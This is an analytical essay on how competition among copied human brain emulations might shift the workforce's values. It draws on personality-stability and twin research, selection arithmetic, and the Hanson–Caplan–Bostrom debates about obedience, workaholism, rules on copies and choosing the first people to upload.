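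Researchers disagree about whether individual changes last. Schimmack (2019) analysed four rounds of a German personality survey over 12 years, using a statistical model to remove measurement error. About two-thirds of the variance in personality came from differences that never changed. The rest came from changes that faded by about 30% a year, so half of a typical change would be gone after two years. *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016), an earlier meta-analysis, put the stable share higher, at 83%.

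Based on the German figures, people who began a year with identical personalities would differ by about 0.4 standard deviations by the end of it. The spread would never exceed about 0.58, however long they lived, because the fading would cancel out further divergence.

*Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, a meta-analysis of 229 studies, however, found that people's changes differed more over longer intervals, and concluded that such differences endure instead of fading back to a set point. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) found a correlation of only 0.31 between personality scores 50 years apart, even after correcting for error. If two-thirds of the variance were permanent, the correlation should have been at least 0.67.

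The 50-year study probably overstates how much adults change, because it began with teenagers. According to *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), stability rises through early life but hardly increases after about age 25. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults who were between 26 and 65 at the start. Their Big Five scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.80 over 12 years. Someone scanned at forty would therefore probably keep most of her personality for at least a decade.

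The evidence on values covers fewer people and countries. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two long German surveys and found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. A later Dutch study, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, reports only two known earlier projects that had followed adults' values across a large part of the lifespan, one German and one Dutch.

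### How far would identical copies diverge?

Those studies compare people who differ in genes and circumstances, whereas copies of one template start out the same. Identical twins are a closer comparison. *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality* followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood and found that genes accounted for 49–53% of the variance in a general measure of personality. Growing up in the same home had no detectable influence. The rest of the variance came from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

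If error makes up a fifth of the total variance, unshared experience accounts for about 30% of the total, or 37.5% of the variance without error. Each twin would then differ from the level their genes predict by about $\sqrt{0.375} = 0.61$ standard deviations. If error made up two-fifths of the total, this difference would be about 0.41. Genes may also matter less than this study suggests. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* cites a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people that attributed about 40% of personality differences to genes.

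*Beyond culture and the family* reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values. Genes therefore seem to contribute to values as well.

Copies would probably diverge less than twins do in ordinary life. Twins have separate brain development and childhoods, while two copies of a forty-year-old share forty years of memories. Adult life may also do little to make twins more different. *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood* (Beam and Sharp, 2024) studied Swedish twins aged 36 to 91 and found that experience tended to maintain existing differences within pairs instead of widening them. Emulated workers might have more unusual lives than these twins, though, particularly if an owner deliberately tried different kinds of training.

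Hanson claimed in 1994 that identical twins who live together differ much more than twins raised apart, and reasoned that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different, including in values. He cited no study for the claim about twins. The study of young twins found no sign that a shared home made them more alike, which is a weaker result than Hanson's claim that it makes them less alike. It is still plausible that a copy would want to stand out, but her employer might prefer standardised workers.

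Owners might not be able to predict which experiences would produce the differences they wanted. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026) reports that earlier research on life events found only weak, unsystematic effects that were hard to replicate. In the paper's own study of 623 people, the effects depended on age, gender and how each person saw the event. An owner might therefore do better to try many experiences on many copies than to design one ideal life.

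### Selecting within a single clan

Suppose that one round of work makes Anna's copies diverge in love of leisure with a standard deviation of 0.1, where 1 is the spread among humans. This is a small spread compared with the figures for ordinary adults. The owner picks the most productive of 1,000 copies, whose expected output is 3.24 standard deviations above the clan's average, measured on the clan's own spread. If the differences in leisure scores have a correlation of −0.2 with the differences in output, the expected change is

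$$-0.2 \times 3.24 \times 0.1 \approx -0.065 .$$

The owner makes the next 1,000 copies from that worker, and they diverge again. After eight rounds, the expected shift is −0.52, slightly more than the −0.50 that sorting could achieve by picking the best of 100 random templates. Ten rounds match the best of 1,000 templates, and every copy still descends from one scan. The table also shows the results if 30% of each acquired change faded every round, as it would in Schimmack's model with one round a year.

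| Rounds | Expected shift if changes last | Standard deviation of that shift | Expected shift if 30% fades each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.065 | 0.10 | −0.065 |
| 8 | −0.52 | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| 10 | −0.65 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50 | −3.24 | 0.69 | −0.22 |
| 100 | −6.48 | 0.98 | −0.22 |

If the changes last, the direction of the shift soon becomes much more predictable than with sorting. The best of 100 templates has a 31% chance of loving leisure more than the average human. After eight rounds of selection within the clan, the chance that Anna's descendants love leisure more than Anna did is about 3%, because selection pushes the same way every time while the accidental changes partly cancel out.

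The steps also add up, because each round of training starts from the previous winner. New scans, by contrast, are each less likely than the last to beat the current best. By the naive calculation, after 100 rounds the clan would love leisure less than anyone alive today.

The rounds could be short in calendar time. If copies need two years of experience to diverge by 0.1, eight rounds take 16 years of their lives. At a hundred times human speed, that is about two calendar months.

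The correlation of −0.2 is the least certain number in the example, because it comes from comparing different people, and changes within one person may not follow the same pattern. One copy who stays late at the office may become a better lawyer and lose interest in leisure, while another who works just as late may become exhausted and do worse. If the correlation among acquired changes were zero, selection would still improve the clan's work, but its values would only drift at random.

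Luck would also slow the process. If a single copy's measured output had a repeatability of 0.5, each step would shrink to 0.046, and it would take 11 rounds to reach −0.50. An owner could reduce the effect of luck by testing several duplicates of each of the 1,000 workers.

### What could stop the drift?

Fading would be the most direct limit on the shift. In the last column of the table, the shift levels off at −0.22 because each round's gain eventually only replaces what has faded. A larger spread would raise the limit. If a year's work made values diverge by 0.4 standard deviations, about as much as personality does in Schimmack's model, the shift would level off near −0.9. If the owner then stopped selecting, the clan's values would return towards Anna's original ones. Whether changes last could therefore matter more than their initial size.

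Even in old age, copies might still come to differ in their values, which would leave differences to select. In the Dutch study, average values changed most among the youngest adults and hardly at all in the oldest generation, but the order of individuals did not become steadily more fixed with age. The correlation over 12 years was 0.34 for the youngest generation, 0.47 for people born between 1946 and 1964, and 0.40 for those born earlier. Leijen and colleagues suggest that some of the oldest people may have had trouble understanding the questions, or that being closer to death had changed their priorities.

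If Anna was scanned at forty and each round took two years, her working descendants would have eighty years of experience after 20 rounds, when the expected shift is −1.3. There is little human evidence about minds with more experience than that. Emulation software might leave out the physical ageing of brain cells, but it could not remove the effects of a very long life's habits and memories without removing some of what the owner wanted to copy. If the owner had to return to a younger backup, as Hanson thought possible, the clan would lose the skills and changes in values it had acquired since then.

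Human plasticity probably also has limits unrelated to age. If a round of work made the copies' output diverge by 5%, the best of 1,000 would produce about 16% more than the average copy, so the owner would have good reason to choose her. Eight rounds of that gain would more than triple output, but the gains would shrink as Anna learned nearly everything that helps with patent law. Changes in values may run out in a similar way. If the spread of new changes shrank by 10% every round, leisure scores could never fall by more than 0.65 in total.

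Selection could still change the copies' values after they ran out of skills to learn. Once all the copies knew the job equally well, the remaining differences in output might come mostly from effort and attitude. Output would then improve more slowly, but it could be more strongly correlated with values than before.

An owner who wanted to keep a value fixed could screen the copies for it. About 38% of the 1,000 copies would end a round within 0.05 standard deviations of the clan's average leisure score. Choosing the best worker from that group would reduce the round's gain in output by only about a tenth. If the owner also protected two other, unrelated values, about 56 copies would qualify, and the reduction would rise to roughly 30%. With ten unrelated values, usually no copy would qualify.

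Screening would also require precise measurement. With a values questionnaire as reliable as the one in Chheda's study, the owner would need to average about 670 tests of each candidate to reduce the error to 0.02 standard deviations. Copies could take the tests at the same time, but testing would still cost money. Shulman worried that competition could force owners to adopt changes that raised productivity, even if those changes might alter values or cause insanity. Giving up a tenth of a 16% gain would lower output by about 1.6% in one round, but the losses would add up over later rounds, and a 2% disadvantage was enough to ruin Ben's clan.

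### New people and borrowed parts

New scans would also add variation, but they would shift values in one direction much more slowly than selection within a clan. Enlarging a random pool from 100 people to 1,000 changes the winner's expected leisure score from −0.50 to −0.65. Selection within Anna's clan could produce the same shift in a little over two rounds, if the changes lasted. New scans are more useful for finding rare abilities or restoring values that competition has already removed.

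Exchanging parts between minds could have a far larger effect. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined that neuroscientists would learn to isolate parts of emulated minds, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that followed a common standard would work together more easily and so be more productive. Emulations would hire specialised modules for language, accounting and eventually decisions about their own lives. Competitors would gradually displace emulations that kept doing everything themselves.

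This would give templates the advantage that recombination gave the Illinois maize. Suppose that output depends equally on ten independent modules. The best whole mind among 100 random templates has an expected output 2.51 standard deviations above average. If an engineer could take the best version of each module from the same 100 people, the combined mind would be

$$\sqrt{10} \times 2.51 \approx 7.9$$

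standard deviations above average, higher than the expected best of all 8 billion people. If each module's contribution to love of leisure had a correlation of −0.2 with its output, the leisure score would fall by about 1.6.

Bostrom acknowledged that a mathematics module might have to suit a particular language module, and that both might have to suit the part that makes decisions. The most efficient bundle could then still be about the size of a human mind. He saw no strong reason to expect this, though, because copied modules would not face the physical constraints of a brain. Exchanging modules would also require engineers to understand minds well enough to take them apart. Selection among experienced copies doesn't require that understanding, so it could begin as soon as the first emulations went to work.

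## Would values that stay within the human range still be preserved?

As long as owners start every copy from an original scan, competition cannot give the workforce a value more extreme than somebody in the pool already holds. But the workforce's average values could still move far from humanity's, and most of the disagreement between people could disappear. Whether human values would be preserved therefore depends on whether that means preserving their range, their average or their diversity.

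### Range, average and diversity

Suppose a pool holds five people with leisure scores of −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, the same as humanity's. The table shows four ways the competition between their clans could turn out.

| Outcome | Clans left | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with equal shares | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
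| The clan with the lowest score does all the work | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| The middle clan does all the work | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The clans do 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, from lowest score to highest | 5 | −0.65 | 1.0 |
| The two extreme clans do half each | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

Every outcome stays between −1.5 and 1.5, but the average and the diversity can still change. If the middle clan wins, the average stays the same but all workers agree. In the uneven split, the average drops while workers differ as much as before. The last row has the largest standard deviation but only two kinds of worker, so the number of clans also matters when measuring diversity.

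A score that is common among individuals can also be extremely unusual as a population's average. About a quarter of people have leisure scores below −0.65, but the average of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so a random group of that size would practically never average −0.65. Each member of a population with that average would pass as an ordinary human, but it is hard to know how its families or elections would work.

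Diversity also protects a group against shared failings. Suppose that one person in twenty would refuse an order to falsify a client's records, and that whether someone refuses depends only on their character. A team of 100 people chosen at random has a 99% chance of including someone who would refuse, but a team of 100 copies of one randomly chosen person has a 5% chance, because either all of the copies would refuse or none would.

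Variety might matter even if it had no practical use. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines that engineers can either emulate many different people or run one person's life, Alice's, the same number of times. All the lives are equally good and none affects the outside world. Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as valuable as a billion different people, and he takes seriously the stronger view that repeating her life adds nothing. If so, lives that differ only in an occasional shade of colour should add very little. A planner who counted every copy as a full life would find the person who needed the fewest resources to emulate and run only copies of that person.

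Working copies would differ by more than a shade of colour, since one copy of Anna might spend thirty years working on patents and another on divorces. Kent's argument is therefore strongest for short-lived copies that all do the same task.

### Hanson's workaholics

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects competition to favour "very able focused workaholics". They are as exceptional as Olympic medallists, billionaires or heads of state, and they love their jobs. They typically work hard for at least half of their waking hours. Most live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, illness or pain, and they remember agreeing to the purpose they were copied for.

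Hanson expects emulated minds to be less neurotic, less interested in sex, less afraid of death and less connected to nature than people today, and more conscientious, agreeable, optimistic, religious and law-abiding. He expects almost all of them to have psychological traits "near the range of human variation". Sorting alone would impose a tighter limit, but Hanson also allows for unusual training and small adjustments to minds. His forecast roughly preserves the range of human values while shifting many averages at once. A thousand clans could still disagree about many things, though less about anything that strongly affected their output.

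Hanson also writes that most emulations would think it good to be an emulation. Competition could produce that result even if most humans would hate the life. If only one person in a hundred could enjoy it, and lenders copied only those people, nearly every emulation would be glad to exist. Their happiness would be real and matter a great deal, but it would not mean that the values of the other 99 had survived.

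### Would owners choose the most obedient people?

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks this picture is much too human. In a 2016 review on Econlib, he asked why owners would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve their employers without complaint. In another Econlib post, he wrote that the "entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated", and that no simple academic theory answers that question.

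In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reports Caplan's argument that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them, and owners could decide both whom to copy and how to treat the copies. In a further Econlib post, Caplan explained how cheap copying would help a cruel owner, who could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much they achieved, and punish any later copy that achieved less. Caplan expected owners to breed emulations for docility, like farm animals. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he concludes that emulations would differ only modestly from other kinds of AI.

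Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that working hours and obedience have varied widely among people who were plainly human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average. He argued that threats of pain are useful mainly for routine physical labour. He considered the few hundred most productive people alive today the best guide to emulations, and nobody uses torture to motivate them. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he added that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he had found no research suggesting robot-like workers do best in modern jobs.

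Caplan and Hanson also tested how much of the book depends on this question. Caplan checked 23 quotations from randomly chosen pages and judged about 80% of the book wrong. Hanson set aside four of these verdicts and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19. Half of those came from Caplan's assumption that emulations would be like robots.

Neither economist has evidence about workers who can be copied and cannot leave. Hanson's examples are people who can resign, so their employers have to persuade them. Caplan pointed to Soviet nuclear scientists who worked in fear of execution, but he conceded that slaves under the Soviet and Nazi regimes were usually unproductive.

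Hanson also argued that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. This offers limited protection, because volunteers would tend to be trusting people, and a promise made before the scan might not bind whoever owned the file fifty years later.

A rough calculation shows how much output an owner would lose by being obsessed with obedience. Suppose obedience is unrelated to skill, and an owner with 1,000 random templates considers only the most obedient of them. As in the earlier examples, lawyers average 100 contracts with a standard deviation of 20.

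| Templates the owner considers | Expected obedience score of the winner | Contracts completed by the best of them | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0 | 165 | None |
| The most obedient 500 | 0.80 | 161 | 2% |
| The most obedient 100 | 1.75 | 150 | 9% |
| The most obedient 10 | 2.66 | 131 | 21% |

An owner who insisted on one of the ten most obedient people would have to save enough on supervision to offset losing a fifth of the output. Otherwise, a rival who tolerated some defiance could charge less. Mild selection for obedience reduces output very little, though, so some shift toward obedience seems likely if workers cannot leave. Caplan's extreme version requires disobedience to be very expensive, or obedience to make people much more productive.

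### All work and no fun

Bostrom described a bleaker future in the essay that contains his scenario of exchangeable mental modules. He suggested that much of the meaning in human life comes from things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, dancing, philosophy, friendship and parenting. People tend to enjoy these things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. Some may also have served as signals of qualities that are hard to observe, such as health or status. But a lender who can test a thousand copies of a lawyer doesn't need such signals to judge her.

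In Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the most successful workers do nothing but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". He thought their world would have lost most of what gives life value, even if they were conscious.

Sorting could hardly produce workers who cared about none of the 14 things on his list. If one person in ten were indifferent to each item, independently of the others, only one person in 100 trillion would be indifferent to all 14. In a random pool of 1,000, the person indifferent to the most items would typically be indifferent to about six and enjoy the other eight. In reality such indifferences overlap, for example in severe depression, so indifference to all 14 is less rare than this. But severely depressed people are unlikely to win a competition for output.

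Engineers could remove more human traits than selection can. *Alexander on Age of Em* quotes the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who expects owners to drug and lobotomise emulations until they can no longer fall in love. Such workers would be unlike anyone in the pool. Hanson replies that much of what Alexander expects owners to remove is useful. Breaks help even motivated workers, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who get on with their colleagues often do better than those who focus only on the task. This is a reason to doubt that the first crude alterations would be profitable, but it would be a weaker one once engineers understood minds better.

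In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that after enough further evolution, our descendants will consciously value having more descendants above all else. Few people today think like that, and sorting cannot create the attitude. He sees no way to prevent this change except to stop evolution, which he thinks would take a strong government over the whole civilisation and might cause the civilisation to decay slowly. Owners who kept a closed pool and always went back to the original scans would stop the evolution of values on a smaller scale.

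Some of the losses on Bostrom's list could happen without anyone's values changing. Parenting could become rare because employers can copy a trained adult instead of waiting decades for a child to grow up. Short-lived copies could make leisure rare too. Suppose Anna rests for 16 hours, then splits into 100 copies that each work for eight hours and then end. Each copy remembers twice as much rest as work. But together, Anna and her copies have lived through 16 hours of rest and 800 hours of work.

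Hanson expects most emulations running at any moment to be short-lived copies of this kind. Anna would love leisure exactly as much as she did when she was scanned, but 98% of the clan's waking life would be work. Even if the range, average and diversity of values all survived, people might have little chance to act on them.

### Rules about hours and copies

*The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) is an email exchange about whether laws could prevent such a future. James Hughes, a bioethicist, had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson answered that he was forecasting it, not recommending it.

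Hughes wanted laws to change what competition rewards. He suggested a 50-hour limit on the working week, a ban on drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that emulations spend at least 30% of their processing time on themselves. The last rule would only partly protect love of leisure, because competition would still remove people who wanted more free time than the law required. Suppose three equally skilled people would choose to work for 65%, 70% and 85% of their running time. Without the rule, the third produces 21% more than the second. With it, the second and third produce the same amount, and the first produces 7% less.

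Hanson thought that only a severe limit on copies of each person could prevent selection. Such a limit would protect diversity directly, because if no clan could do more than 1% of the work, at least 100 clans would have to share it. With the correlation of −0.2 from the earlier examples, the best 100 of 1,000 random templates would have an average leisure score of −0.35, compared with −0.65 for a single winner. But those 100 lawyers would complete an average of 135 contracts, while the single best would complete 165.

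Differences like this would tempt owners to cheat. In Hanson's example, an emulation called John Smith needs 10,000 workers. A computer to run each one costs $1 a year, but the legal wage is $100, so legal workers would cost him $1 million a year. If he secretly made 10,000 copies of himself, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. Inspectors might need to check every computer in the world that could run an emulation efficiently. Hanson and Hughes agreed that this would require global governance. Bostrom likewise thought that a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making power, might be needed to control evolution.

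Hanson also objected on moral grounds. He thought that creating lives worth living is good and that copies would soon diverge enough to count mostly as separate people, so preventing vast numbers of them from existing would be a serious loss. This objection applies to limiting the total number of emulations. A limit on each clan's share could leave the total unchanged and replace some of Anna's copies with other people's, which Kent would probably consider an improvement.

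### Choosing the first people for their character

Another approach is to choose the pool carefully before competition starts. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) uses Schwartz's ten basic values to describe who should be uploaded first. The ideal candidate cares about the welfare of all people, is kind to those nearby and has little interest in power. Candidates would also have to be between 21 and 65, with no serious brain injury, no violent convictions and none of the psychiatric diagnoses on an exclusion list.

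The search for candidates would be worldwide. After application forms and personality tests, the finalists would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so the researchers could see how they behaved in ordinary life. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to scan several AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one of the emulations behaved badly.

The choice of person also matters in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), which proposes making AI safe by training it to imitate one particular person, with the help of recordings from that person's brain, until it is in effect an emulation. The author expects a typical emulation to care at least a little about its original, but thinks near-perfect loyalty is possible only for "some but not all humans". Somebody would therefore have to identify the right people. The author also expects an emulation's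 goals to drift unless someone takes countermeasures. The plan aims to preserve one individual's values rather than humanity's, because the author does not believe that shared "human values" exist.

In a closed pool, the choice of people would set lasting limits on the workforce's values. If everyone in it had a benevolence score of at least 1, the workforce's average could never fall below 1, however much ruthlessness helped people get work. A random pool of 1,000 would contain about 160 people with scores below −1, and any of them could in principle win all the work.

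Imperfect tests would lower this floor. Suppose a laboratory chose 100 people who all scored 2 on a questionnaire with a repeatability of 0.79. Their true scores would average about 1.8, and the lowest would probably be around 0.6. Applicants might also lie to win a reward that Feygin and colleagues describe as a form of immortality. Deception would be harder if the laboratory tested copies in staged situations, as Shulman proposed. But if scanning destroyed the brain, a laboratory that rejected a template at that stage would have ended someone's life and then refused to run their emulation.

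Choosing people for their character would also deliberately change the average. The most benevolent tenth of humanity scores an average of 1.75 on benevolence, a much larger shift than sorting by output would probably cause in any one value. Choosing for character could reduce diversity too. Feygin and colleagues want people from many cultures, but they would exclude anyone whose behaviour is far from normal. Selecting for skill at philosophy, in the hope that wise people would correct their own mistakes, would probably leave few religious believers in the pool.

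Somebody would also have to decide what counts as good character. Feygin and colleagues would exclude the research team and their relatives from scanning, which rules out the crudest favouritism, but the team would still write the tests. A government might count obedience as a virtue. Even kind people want different things, and *3. Uploading* warns that emulations would not be aligned with humans or with one another, because humans are not aligned with one another either.

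Rival pools may be the hardest problem. The calculation for obedience also applies to kindness, so considering only the kindest 100 of 1,000 random templates would reduce the best lawyer's output by 9%. A wider search would reduce the loss. If scouts could measure everyone perfectly, the best lawyer among the kindest 1% of humanity would complete about 213 contracts, compared with 228 for the best of all 8 billion people. That 7% loss would still let a rival that didn't select for kindness offer lower prices.

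If a less careful laboratory started with 1% of the work and its copies multiplied 1% faster per round than the kinder pool's, they would do half of the work after about 460 rounds, or about 48 if they multiplied 10% faster. The kinder pool could keep its majority for longer if its copies started with more experience, or if customers paid more for workers they could trust. Without such an advantage, the kind templates would remain in storage while lenders ran copies of other people.
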